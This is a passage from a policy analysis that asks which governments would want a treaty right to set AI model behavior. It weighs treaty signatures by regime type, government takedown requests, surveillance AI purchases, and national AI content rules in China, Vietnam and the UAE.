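On either account, the governments that refused to sign were objecting partly to a symbol and a procedure, and those that signed gained little new control over the internet. The signatories also gave up very little, whereas a state that joined an AI treaty would give up the option of building frontier models. The Dubai signatures are therefore better evidence of governments' attitudes toward state control than of what they would give up to get it.

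### Who signed in Dubai

Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty, 89 did so (Ermert, 2012, *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution*). Russia, China, Brazil and the Arab states led the signatories. The United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and most of Europe did not sign, and neither did India, Kenya or Costa Rica.

Aguerre (2013), in *Beyond Dubai*, gives the split by regime type on the Democracy Index. This index comes from EIU, the research arm of the company that publishes *The Economist*, and differs from the V-Dem index. It sorts countries into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes (which hold elections but often rig them) and authoritarian regimes. Among the delegations in each class, the treaty's signatories were:

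- 9 percent of full democracies
- 51.2 percent of flawed democracies
- 81.5 percent of hybrid regimes
- 91.4 percent of authoritarian regimes

The first figure seems slightly too low. The ITU's official list of signatories includes three countries that the 2012 index rated as full democracies (Mauritius, South Korea and Uruguay), or about 12 percent of all full democracies. This hardly affects the overall pattern. Of the 83 signatories that the index rated, 58 (70 percent) were hybrid or authoritarian regimes, as critics of a behavior-setting right would predict.

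However, some governments did not decide independently. No European Union member signed, and EU members made up about half of the full democracies present and a good share of the flawed ones. Among the remaining governments, 3 of 11 full democracies and about two-thirds of the flawed democracies signed. Excluding the EU narrows the gap between democracies and autocracies but does not eliminate it.

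Wealth is another possible explanation, since most of the signatories were developing countries. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) looked for a link between declining democracy and voting with China in the UN General Assembly. It concluded that the voting patterns depended heavily on the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 mostly developing countries, and that most of its members are not democracies. A poor autocracy that signed in Dubai may have been siding with its bloc, so income or alliances may explain part of the apparent effect of regime type.

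The countries that refused to sign were a more serious problem for the Dubai treaty than those that joined, though critics of a right to set AI behavior usually worry about who would join. The Internet Governance Project estimated that the countries refusing to sign had about two-thirds of the world's telecommunications and internet economy. A phone treaty can work without them, since calls still go through under other arrangements. A treaty to limit frontier AI could not work after a similar walkout, because the United States alone has most of the computing power.

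### Did they sign for roaming charges?

Aguerre, an Argentina-based researcher on internet governance, accepts that the correlation is striking but disputes the usual explanation. She argues that most Latin American signatories signed "in spite of the Internet and not because of" it. The treaty encouraged competition in mobile roaming, required clearer information about roaming prices, and covered maritime communications and access for people with disabilities. An attached resolution dealt with landlocked countries' access to fiber-optic cables. In her view, these benefits were more concrete and valuable to the region than any of the treaty's language on the internet.

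Most of the region signed, but Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru did not. Of the region's two full democracies, Uruguay signed and Costa Rica refused. Aguerre notes that most of these governments had no history of trying to wall off a national internet, and that many took part in international bodies where companies and civil society also have a say. Brazil sets its domestic internet policy through a committee of this kind. The internet was also less important to developing economies at the time, when 24.4 percent of people in developing countries used it, compared with 70.2 percent in developed ones.

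Her evidence is indirect, because she infers motives from what governments had done before and what they stood to gain, and does not quote officials explaining why they signed. Still, she identifies a general problem with inferring preferences from signatures. A government has to accept or reject nearly all of a treaty, so its signature does not by itself show which terms it wanted.

In the model of who joins an agreement, *a* is the value of the telecom benefits, *v* is the value of the clause on state control, and every government loses 2 by signing.

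| Government | Telecom benefits (a) | State control (v) | Total | Signs? | Would it sign without the control clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheaper roaming | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Wants control | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Wants both | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Wants roaming but dislikes control | 3 | −2 | 1 | No | Yes |

Three of these four imaginary governments sign, but the control clause attracts only one of them, and it drives the fourth away. The list of signatories alone doesn't show how the first three differ. The fourth resembles the United Kingdom, whose delegation said it had come for a revised treaty, "but not at any cost".

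Because the treaty bundled several issues together, signing it is weaker evidence that a government was attracted by the provisions on the state's role. This applies to autocracies as well as Latin American democracies. Authoritarian governments also care about roaming charges and undersea cables, and some of the 91.4 percent that signed would presumably have done so without any provisions on the state's role.

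Some of the evidence from Dubai is less affected by bundling because it concerns individual clauses. Only 77 governments voted for the right of access, so at least 12 of the 89 signatories signed a treaty containing a right they had not voted for. The proposals are even better evidence of what governments wanted, since governments chose what to draft. On the 2012 index, seven of the eight governments that proposed a right to manage the internet were authoritarian, and the other, Iraq, was a hybrid regime.

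Of the three meanings of "mainly attracts", Dubai therefore best supports the one about desire, since authoritarian governments were the ones that asked for control. It is much weaker evidence that such a right changes who joins, because the treaty they signed never included the right they asked for. With an AI treaty, it would also be hard to tell whether the right changed who joined if the treaty offered computing power, access to models and security guarantees as well.

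### What the cybercrime convention grants

The UN Convention against Cybercrime requires members to criminalize acts including hacking, online fraud, online child sexual abuse and sharing intimate images without consent. Members must also give their police powers such as ordering a company to preserve or hand over data, searching computers and collecting traffic data in real time. They can ask each other for electronic evidence in cases well beyond computer crime. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* describes the convention as the first global framework for sharing such evidence for all serious offences.

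Much of the opposition stems from the convention's definition of a serious offence, which is one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A government could make insulting the president punishable by five years and then ask another member for a critic's messages. TechCentral.ie's *UN member states sign cybercrime agreement despite industry, activist opposition* (2025) reports that human-rights groups and US businesses had raised concerns. Critics say that the convention expands surveillance while leaving each country to decide what safeguards to apply. The text does prohibit members from using the convention to suppress human rights, and it lets a state refuse a request that seems intended to punish someone for their political opinions.

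Under the convention, a government that wants data from a foreign company can go through the company's home state, which has authority over it. A state using the AI right would similarly depend on the developer's home state. But the convention concerns evidence about particular people, not what millions of users read, and the home state can refuse individual requests. Members also give up nothing comparable to frontier AI.

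### Who has signed it

Seventy-one states and the European Union signed the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi on October 25 and 26, 2025. They included Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and, as the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime observed, several of their adversaries. By October 20, 2026, the convention's page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl listed 94 states. The convention remains open for signature until the end of 2026.

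EIU's index for 2025 rates 89 of the 94 states, omitting Brunei, the Maldives, Nauru, Palau and San Marino. The table compares the signatories with those of the Dubai treaty, using the index for each treaty's year. It counts every rated country that did not sign, including those that were absent or ineligible. Aguerre's Dubai figures cover only the delegations at the conference, so the table's are lower than hers for every class except full democracies.

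| Class on the Democracy Index | Signed in Dubai, 2012 | Signed in Hanoi, October 2025 | Signed the cybercrime convention by October 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracies | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 26 (50%) | 19 of 26 (73%) |
| Flawed democracies | 22 of 54 (41%) | 15 of 48 (31%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |
| Hybrid regimes | 24 of 37 (65%) | 9 of 32 (28%) | 11 of 32 (34%) |
| Authoritarian regimes | 34 of 51 (67%) | 30 of 61 (49%) | 35 of 61 (57%) |

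Unlike in Dubai, full democracies are the most likely to have signed, and hybrid regimes are the least likely. Democracies make up 48 percent of the convention's rated signatories, compared with 44 percent of all countries in the index. Of the 19 full democracies that have signed, 17 had refused to sign in Dubai.

Bloc membership matters here too, since 18 of the 43 democratic signatories are EU members and the EU itself signed in Hanoi. Regime type still makes little difference among countries outside the EU, where 58 percent of full democracies, 51 percent of flawed democracies and 57 percent of authoritarian regimes have signed.

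The choice of index matters somewhat more. EIU classifies India and Indonesia, which both signed in September 2026, as flawed democracies, but V-Dem counts them among the autocracies, according to Democracy Without Borders' summary of V-Dem's 2026 report. Counting both as autocracies would lower the democratic share of signatories from 48 to 46 percent.

### Do the democratic signatures count?

Democracies made up a smaller share of the convention's first signatories than of those that signed later. In Hanoi, 58 percent of the rated signatories were hybrid or authoritarian. Another 23 states, including Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway, signed over the following year, according to the dates on Overheid.nl. Of the 22 rated countries among them, 15 were democracies. The early members of an AI treaty could be similarly unrepresentative of its eventual membership.

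But states must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to be bound by its main obligations. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified, and all three are authoritarian. If the rated signatories were equally likely to ratify first, the chance of three authoritarian regimes would be about 6 percent, which is suggestive but weak evidence. Authoritarian governments may just ratify faster because they don't face a skeptical parliament. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, so the mix of governments could still be quite different when it does.

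When they ratified, these three states all refused to be bound by the convention's procedure for settling disputes, which can end at the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which it considers contrary to sharia, its own laws and its social values. It thus kept the evidence-sharing powers while avoiding any outside ruling on how it uses those powers. A state could try to do the same with an AI treaty, accepting the right to set model behavior but not the supervision, unless the treaty barred such reservations.

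Democracies seem to have signed for reasons other than those critics feared. The Global Initiative attributes the interest to real opportunities many countries see in the convention, such as better international cooperation. Police in democracies need evidence from abroad to investigate fraud and child abuse, so democratic governments can benefit from the same powers that a repressive government could misuse. Some governments may also sign mainly for appearances, as some states that practice torture have done with the UN Convention against Torture.

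The democratic signatures are more impressive because many of these governments already had an alternative in the older Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which also provides for cooperation on electronic evidence. That convention had 82 parties by June 2, 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The new convention presumably adds less for those parties than for Russia or China, which never joined the older one. Democracies signed anyway, perhaps because the new convention would let them request evidence from many more countries.

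The democratic signatures weaken the pattern from Dubai because they show that a treaty can contain powers useful for repression without mainly attracting repressive governments, as long as it also offers something democracies want. Help with criminal investigations was probably what attracted the democracies, so their signatures don't show that they value control over information. A behavior-setting right would have the same broad appeal only if democracies wanted something from it, such as models that follow their schools' curricula or know their laws.

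Among the ten countries that matter most for frontier AI, a government's choice on the 2012 Dubai treaty is a poor guide to its choice on the later cybercrime convention. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil signed both, and the United States signed neither. The United Arab Emirates and South Korea have signed only the Dubai treaty, while India, Canada, France and Australia have signed only the cybercrime convention.

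### Civilian nuclear help

Neither of these treaties requires a government to give up a powerful technology. The NPT does, which makes its bargain the most similar to the proposed AI treaty. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that are able to help them develop it promise to do so. A treaty that offered governments a say over AI models in exchange for not building them would follow the same logic.

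Nearly every country has joined the NPT, so its membership provides almost no evidence about which regimes find this bargain attractive. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Any selection problem would have to be in which governments use the treaty's benefits.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow used data on countries since 1972 to test whether those that received help from the IAEA's technical cooperation program were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The program provides equipment, training and expert advice for projects ranging from cancer treatment to uranium processing. Brown and Kaplow distinguished help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, because the same skills and equipment can serve a weapons program. Countries that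 received fuel-cycle help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the difference was statistically significant.

This result may reflect selection, if governments already interested in the bomb asked for fuel-cycle projects as cover. Or it may reflect something closer to moral hazard, if the help made a weapons program cheaper and more tempting for governments that had no such plans. Statistical controls can help separate these explanations, but they cannot fully capture a government's secret intentions. Few countries have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can also strongly affect the estimates.

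The study also does not show that the promise of help attracted would-be proliferators to the NPT. The IAEA assists some of its members that are outside the treaty, including Pakistan, so a government did not have to join the NPT to get this help. Under the AI offer, by contrast, only states that accept the limits would receive the right. The study also compares countries by whether they sought nuclear weapons, not by regime type, and democracies have sought them too.

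The difference between kinds of help carries over best to AI treaties. Fuel-cycle assistance was risky because it was useful for both electricity and bombs, whereas a hospital radiotherapy machine brings a country no closer to a weapon. Rights to set AI behavior cover a similar range, from the local dialect to the official version of history, and the governments with the worst intentions would presumably be most interested in the latter. The comparison is limited, however, because fuel-cycle help could bring a country closer to what it had promised not to build, and control over a foreign chatbot would not.

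## Which governments already ask companies to control information?

Governments regularly ask technology companies to take down search results, videos and posts. In one respect, these requests are better evidence of what governments want than treaty signatures, because a government chooses each request separately but accepts a treaty as a package. But a government sacrifices almost nothing by asking, so a request to delete a video does not show that it would give up frontier AI for more control over information.

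### Requests to Google

Google has published figures on government requests for more than a decade. The figures include court orders, requests from officials, and cases where a government asks Google to check content against the company's own rules. Maynard explains in *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* that one request can cover many items, such as web addresses, videos or accounts. Maynard was a main author of the Greater China part of Google's report for ten years.

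Google's *Government requests to remove content* lists 40,239 requests, covering 604,741 items, for the first half of 2024. The number of requests was 950 in the first half of 2011 and peaked at 60,159 in the first half of 2023.

*Content removal attempts from Google this decade* (2025), by the virtual private network seller Surfshark, counts nearly 330,000 government requests to remove content from Google between January 2020 and June 2024. The requests came from almost 150 countries. Russia sent 64 percent of them, South Korea 10 percent and India 5 percent. The rest of the top 15 are Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, France, Germany, Indonesia, Pakistan, Taiwan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam. The list seems fairly stable, since it includes all ten countries ranked highest in Google's *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021*.

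Most requests therefore come from autocracies, although most of the countries on the list are democracies. V-Dem's index for 2025 counts eight of the 15 as democracies, and EIU's counts ten, including India and Indonesia. Excluding Russia's requests, South Korea accounts for about 28 percent of the total.

Adjusting for the number of internet users changes the order again. At the start of 2024, Russia had roughly 130 million users, South Korea 50 million and India 750 million. Over the four and a half years, Russia made about 1,600 requests per million users, South Korea 660 and India 20. Russia's rate is about two and a half times South Korea's, while its total is more than six times as large. The number of Google users would be a better denominator, and using it would probably raise South Korea's rate, because many South Koreans use a domestic search engine, Naver.

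The choice of platform also matters. Meher and Zhang (2023), in *Democracy and Internet Control*, added up government requests to Google and Twitter from 2009 to 2022 and grouped the countries by regime type, using V-Dem's Regimes of the World data.

| What is counted | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to Google | 240,175 (73%) | 87,894 (27%) |
| Items named in requests to Google | 2,390,667 (60%) | 1,621,191 (40%) |
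| Requests to Twitter | 141,600 (52%) | 130,997 (48%) |
| Accounts named in requests to Twitter | 341,461 (38%) | 554,594 (62%) |

Meher and Zhang conclude that democracies remove as much content as autocracies do. This overstates their Google results, where autocracies lead on both measures, but it reasonably summarizes the two platforms together. Adding Facebook's figures would probably make democracies more prominent. Comparitech's *Which government censors tech giants the most?* counts requests across several platforms and ranks Brazil seventh, with 36,151, and Germany tenth, with 19,040. About 70 percent of each country's requests went to Facebook. Russia is far ahead in this count too, with 179,765.

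### Why China barely appears

In 2020, China sent Google 172 requests about YouTube, Search and Blogger, while the United States sent 436. China then stopped sending them. It blocks Google's services, so it has little reason to make requests. According to FREE Policy Briefs (2026), the Chinese government uses its "Great Firewall" to control access to foreign platforms and relies on domestic technology companies to help with censorship. Russia, by contrast, left many Western platforms open until recently.

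Request counts therefore miss some of the governments with the most control over information. The counts are highest where a government wants to influence a foreign service it hasn't blocked, and a right to set AI behavior would also be most useful there. China would probably value that right little, because it can get such control without a treaty.

Russia may now be dropping out of the data in the same way. Human Rights Watch reports that Russian authorities block or slow down platforms that do not comply with censorship laws, while promoting Russian alternatives. Google's worldwide total fell to about 25,000 requests in the first half of 2025, according to Voronoi (2026), a data visualization site. The most common reason was privacy and security, with 4,958 requests, so governments cited national security no more often than that. A year earlier, they had cited it 11,886 times, and Surfshark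 found that Russia sends nearly all the requests of that kind. Russia's requests must therefore have dropped sharply, and it seems unlikely that this was because the government had become more tolerant of YouTube.

### What governments want removed

The reasons governments give for their requests differ more clearly by regime type than the total numbers of requests do. In Surfshark's count, Russia sent 96 percent of the requests that cited national security and 95 percent of those that cited copyright. National security accounts for about 44 percent of Russia's requests, and copyright for about 32 percent. National security requests from all countries rose from 4,205 in the second half of 2021 to 23,410 in the second half of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

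By contrast, about four-fifths of South Korea's requests concern privacy and security, a category that includes identity theft and explicit images published without consent. Outside Russia, the most common reasons for requests are privacy and security, defamation, and fraud.

Some requests from democracies hardly reflect what the government itself wants. Google cites three French court orders to remove 115 web addresses from search results and block 157 domains, because the websites had infringed the plaintiffs' rights to broadcast sports matches. Google counts these as government requests, although private parties brought the cases. Australia's online safety regulator, by contrast, acted on its own behalf when it asked Google to remove nine pages showing crime, cruelty and violence.

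Maynard finds in *Three Things Worth Noticing in the Google Removal Request Data* that France, Germany, India and Brazil dominate the defamation requests. Their courts regularly order removals under laws that cover more speech than US defamation law. A smaller group of countries, with a different record on press freedom, accounts for a disproportionate share of the requests that cite criticism of the government.

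Statistics for 2020 fit this pattern only weakly. They combine Google's data for YouTube, Search and Blogger with scores from Freedom House, a US nonprofit that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties from 0 (least free) to 100. The 1,006 entries cover 86 countries, with a separate entry for each product and reason. A negative correlation means that less free countries sent more requests.

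| Reason for the request | Entries | Correlation with freedom score |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,006 | −0.14 |
| Defamation | 179 | −0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| National security | 60 | −0.25 |
| Criticism of the government | 23 | −0.52 |

The overall correlation is weak, since freedom scores account for only about 2 percent of the variation in the number of requests. Russia could explain much of the correlation, because it sent 29,712 of the 40,370 requests in these data. Qatar and Iraq, which Freedom House also rates as not free, sent one and two requests that year. The result for criticism of the government is the most relevant to censorship, but it is based on 23 entries.

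Stated reasons can also be misleading. Google notes that governments have used defamation, privacy and even copyright law to try to remove political speech. Some of Russia's copyright requests and some defamation cases in democracies may therefore be political. Google's *What is a content removal request?* also mentions five fake orders that private individuals wrote in the name of German courts.

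If democracies made the same requests about AI, most would fall under compliance with local law. A chatbot can repeat a libel or reveal someone's private information just as a website can, and a court may want it to stop. Requests about national security or criticism of the government are closer to making a model omit political topics. Democratic and authoritarian governments might therefore both want a right to set AI behavior, but a right limited to libel, privacy and fraud would probably disappoint the Russian government much more than the South Korean one.

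Democratic governments also seem to worry about how removals look. Meher and Zhang used the timing of elections as a natural experiment and found that democratic governments, unlike autocracies, sent significantly fewer takedown requests as an election approached. They attribute the difference to politicians' concern for their reputations. If they are right, leaders of democracies may put less value on any part of the right to set AI behavior that voters would regard as censorship.

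### How often companies comply

*What Transparency Reports Can Tell Us about Platform Engagement* (Bruns, 2024) describes a conference talk in which Sergei Pashakhin compared transparency reports from Google, Meta and Twitter for 2013 to 2022. He had expected autocracies and countries becoming more autocratic to make more requests than democracies, and platforms to comply with them less often. This was true of countries becoming more autocratic, which made significantly more requests than democracies and saw lower compliance. In all countries, platforms usually complied with less than half of the requests.

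Bruns gives no figures for these differences and found the distinction between autocracies and countries becoming autocratic unclear. That distinction matters because V-Dem still classed some of the countries becoming more autocratic as democracies in 2025. Meher and Zhang compared autocracies with democracies directly and found almost no difference on Twitter, which complied with 38.5 percent of requests from autocracies and 38.7 percent from democracies.

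Companies may not act on a government's requests, even when it sends many. Around the day Bangladesh repealed its Cybersecurity Act in 2025, the country's telecommunications regulator sent Google 89 requests about 166 YouTube URLs, according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025*. Google took no action on any of them because the regulator had not provided enough information.

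Low compliance suggests that a binding right would give both democracies and autocracies more than they can get by asking. They would gain little if the refused requests were badly written or concerned pages that no longer exist, and much more if companies rejected the requests as political censorship.

### Who buys surveillance AI

Governments that want political control can also buy tools for it. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied international sales of facial recognition AI from 2008 to 2021. They started with the sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, used a financial database to find companies the report had missed, and searched company websites and news coverage for more deals. They found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. Chinese companies made 250 of them and US companies 215.

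The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies. Beraja and colleagues used Polity, an index that scores countries from −10 to 10, to compare 48 mature democracies (scores of 7 or more) with 52 autocracies and weak democracies. On average, the mature democracies made more than twice as many deals, 18.2 each compared with 8.5. But they are also richer and buy more advanced technology in general, so the study compares surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, such as robotics:

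trade = β₀ + β₁(autocracy) + β₂(AI) + β₃(autocracy × AI) + controls

"Trade" is 1 if an exporting country sells a technology to an importing country and 0 otherwise. "Autocracy" is 1 if the importer is an autocracy or weak democracy, and "AI" is 1 if the technology is surveillance AI. The controls include the size of the two countries' economies and the distance between the countries. The coefficient β₃ measures how much more autocracies and weak democracies favor surveillance AI over other technologies than mature democracies do.

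For all exporters together, β₃ is 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points, while β₁ is −0.038, meaning that autocracies and weak democracies are 3.8 points less likely to import the other technologies. The two effects nearly cancel out. After the controls, these countries are about as likely as mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from a given exporter, even though they buy less of other advanced technology.

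The difference is much larger for Chinese exports. Autocracies and weak democracies are about 22 points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, while the two groups' imports of other frontier technologies from China are similar. The standard error is about 10 points, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. For US exports, the estimate of −1.5 points is indistinguishable from zero.

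Some of the Chinese difference could come from the sellers. China may subsidize sales to friendly governments, and three of the 23 US companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have restricted their own sales. Beraja and colleagues found a similar but smaller pattern in deals made before the first of these restrictions, in 2018. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the pattern.

The timing of purchases gives better evidence of demand. The study uses a database of news reports to measure protests, violence and other unrest in each country and year. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the chance that it bought Chinese surveillance AI that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical controls. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and mature democracies showed no such response. Unrest did not lead autocracies and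 weak democracies to buy more surveillance AI from the United States or more of China's other frontier technologies, but they did buy more Chinese weapons.

In the abstract of the study's September 2023 version, Beraja and colleagues stressed that imports from the United States showed no bias toward autocracies. The 2025 abstract omits this, although the estimates for US exports are the same, and the new version gives more prominence to what autocracies buy from all countries. It also reports that election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought surveillance AI during unrest, whether from China or the United States, though the US estimate is less certain. Beraja and colleagues suggest that governments seeking more control may buy surveillance tools and weaken elections at the same time, and they do not conclude that the technology caused the decline.

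### Why surveillance is weaker evidence

Facial recognition helps a government find people, while control over a chatbot lets it influence what people learn. A government may want both, but it could also buy cameras because it can't control what its citizens read and expects some of them to protest. The trade data also include ordinary uses and private buyers. One deal supplied security equipment for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and another helped Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' assets.

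Democracies are also interested in watching people. In *Compared to authoritarian governments, democracies request user data from Facebook*, Panao studied Facebook's reports for 176 countries from 2013 to 2023 and found that democracies requested user data at a higher rate than authoritarian governments. Police need such data for ordinary criminal investigations, so these requests are weak evidence of whether a government wants to control what people read.

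The finding about unrest may be the most useful one for an AI treaty, because it suggests that a government's desire for control can grow quickly in a crisis. A government might join in a calm year because it wants models that speak the local language well, then use its right to set AI behavior to suppress news of protests a few years later. This would be moral hazard rather than adverse selection, because the government's aim would have changed after it joined.

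Removal requests resemble the right to set AI behavior more than surveillance purchases do, because they concern what a foreign company shows to users in one country. But they usually target particular items that already exist, while the right would let governments set a model's default answers in advance. Both autocracies and democracies have passed laws on what AI models may produce, and these laws are more direct evidence of what governments want from chatbots.

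## What do authoritarian governments want from AI models, and do they need a treaty to get it?

China has regulated what chatbots produce since August 15, 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system". It also bans content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A company could obey the bans by making its model refuse certain questions. The duty to uphold socialist values goes further, because officials could use it to demand answers that follow a particular political line.

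In China, before launching a service that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Slovak research institute that studies Asia. The regulator also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions. After a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that companies such as 360 had become more accurate at blocking sensitive political content and pornography.

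Some of China's newer AI rules have little to do with politics. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that rules for AI that imitates human interaction took effect on July 15, 2026. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) on the draft described the rules as a significant expansion beyond content control, aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. Companies must assess the safety of these services before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. But the draft also called for training data "consistent with socialist core values", according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

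Vietnam, like China, requires chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics, according to *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article by coauthors of Freedom House's annual report on internet freedom. The requirement applies to foreign as well as domestic developers. Vietnam therefore already claims in its own law much of what a right to set AI behavior would grant, but it has no treaty that obliges other countries' companies to cooperate.

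### National models

Other authoritarian governments are trying to build their own AI. In June 2025, Russia and Belarus launched a joint plan to develop AI based on "fundamental and traditional values". Just Security points out that both governments use the same justification when they restrict access to the global internet. Iran's vice president for science announced a national AI platform in March 2025 and called it part of a "war of chips and algorithms". A senior scientist on the project said the platform would keep working even if Iran were completely cut off from the global internet.

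Thailand's case is more ambiguous. In early 2025 a government science agency released Pathumma LLM, a language model trained to "understand Thai context and culture". That is a reasonable goal, since most developers neglect Thai. But Thai law severely restricts criticism of the monarchy, and the Just Security article predicts that AI companies that give in to government pressure will build such restrictions into their systems. The article bases this prediction on Thai law and presents no tests of how Pathumma answers questions about the king.

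The governments behind these projects want three different things. China and Vietnam want control over political content, Thailand wants a model that knows the country, and Iran wants a service that foreigners cannot switch off. Russia and Belarus seem to want both control and independence. A right to set the behavior of foreign models could satisfy a government that wants control or local knowledge, but would do little for one that wants independence. Iran, for example, would lose access to any chatbot hosted abroad if it disconnected from the global internet, as it did during mass protests that began in January 2026.

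### The UAE's version of ChatGPT

The United Arab Emirates has turned to a foreign developer. On February 6, 2026, Albergotti reported in the news outlet Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

OpenAI officials confirmed that the company was designing a fine-tuned version for the UAE government to use. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, it would accommodate the UAE's political outlook and speech restrictions as well as its language. One person who worked on the project, also unnamed, said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Albergotti added that the parties were still working out the details and that the chatbot "may" come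 with content restrictions.

The article is therefore good evidence that the UAE wanted a localized model, but weaker evidence that it wanted a politically loyal one. The article also describes a tool for government use. OpenAI planned to keep offering everyone else in the UAE the global version of ChatGPT, adapting it where Emirati law prohibits certain content and telling users when it did so. A chatbot for officials might affect how the state treats people, but it would not directly change what most residents read.

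OpenAI's localization policy, published the same day, forbids changing the substance or balance of facts in ChatGPT. It is hard to judge whether the UAE's version would have complied, because a model can follow a government's political line through emphasis and tone without stating anything false.

Four days later, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with Inception, a G42 company, to put AI into government offices. It started with procurement and personnel. OpenAI's own agreements with Abu Dhabi followed on November 2. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, lists four of them:

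- a system that helps officials check permit and certificate applications against government rules, starting with food imports
- AI for investment analysis at Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor
- AI for the state oil company, ADNOC
- a five-year agreement with G42's subsidiary Inception42 to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE

The permit system uses OpenAI models running on chips in data centers inside the UAE, and officials make the final decisions. A senior official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, that the partnership began in early 2026.

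These announcements show no sign of the politically loyal chatbot. The state news agency's text, published in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), mentions neither a localized ChatGPT nor limits on what the models may discuss. OpenAI and G42 may have abandoned the idea or made it part of the five-year agreement, or they may not be discussing it publicly. The UAE has demonstrably obtained administrative software, local computing and a long-term supplier.

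It obtained these without a treaty and without promising to limit its own AI. But it had a lot to offer in return, and few other governments could offer as much. MGX, a G42-backed investment vehicle, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking a further $50 billion in early 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes plans for a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in similar infrastructure in the United States.

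### How Chinese models answer political questions

Audits of Chinese models show how much a government can achieve by regulating its own companies. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations with each model. They based the questions on events China had censored on social media, topics from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages China had blocked. All the models answered in Chinese, and all but one also answered in English.

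In Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were arguably worse than refusals. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison for calling for political reform, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models and about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM.

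Chinese models might differ for reasons other than regulation, such as the text they were trained on. Pan and Xu tested this in two ways. Switching to English should remove most of the difference if Chinese-language training data fully explained it, but the language mattered much less than where the developer was based. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics, such as public information about top leaders, which suggests they had no general tendency to refuse.

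The timing is also consistent with regulation causing the censorship. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused much less often than the later Chinese models. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot establish causation. The sizes of the differences may also be out of date, because Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023 and only two of the nine models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, date from their second round of tests in 2025.

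Refusal rates are also a poor guide to what information a censored model contains. *DeepSeek's double life*, by Gazzetta, a research lab that studies media in restrictive countries, compares DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini as advisers to Chinese workers. The lab gave each model five scenarios, including illegal overtime at technology companies in Hangzhou, a protest by delivery drivers, and the 2018 Jasic case, in which the authorities arrested workers who were trying to form an independent union.

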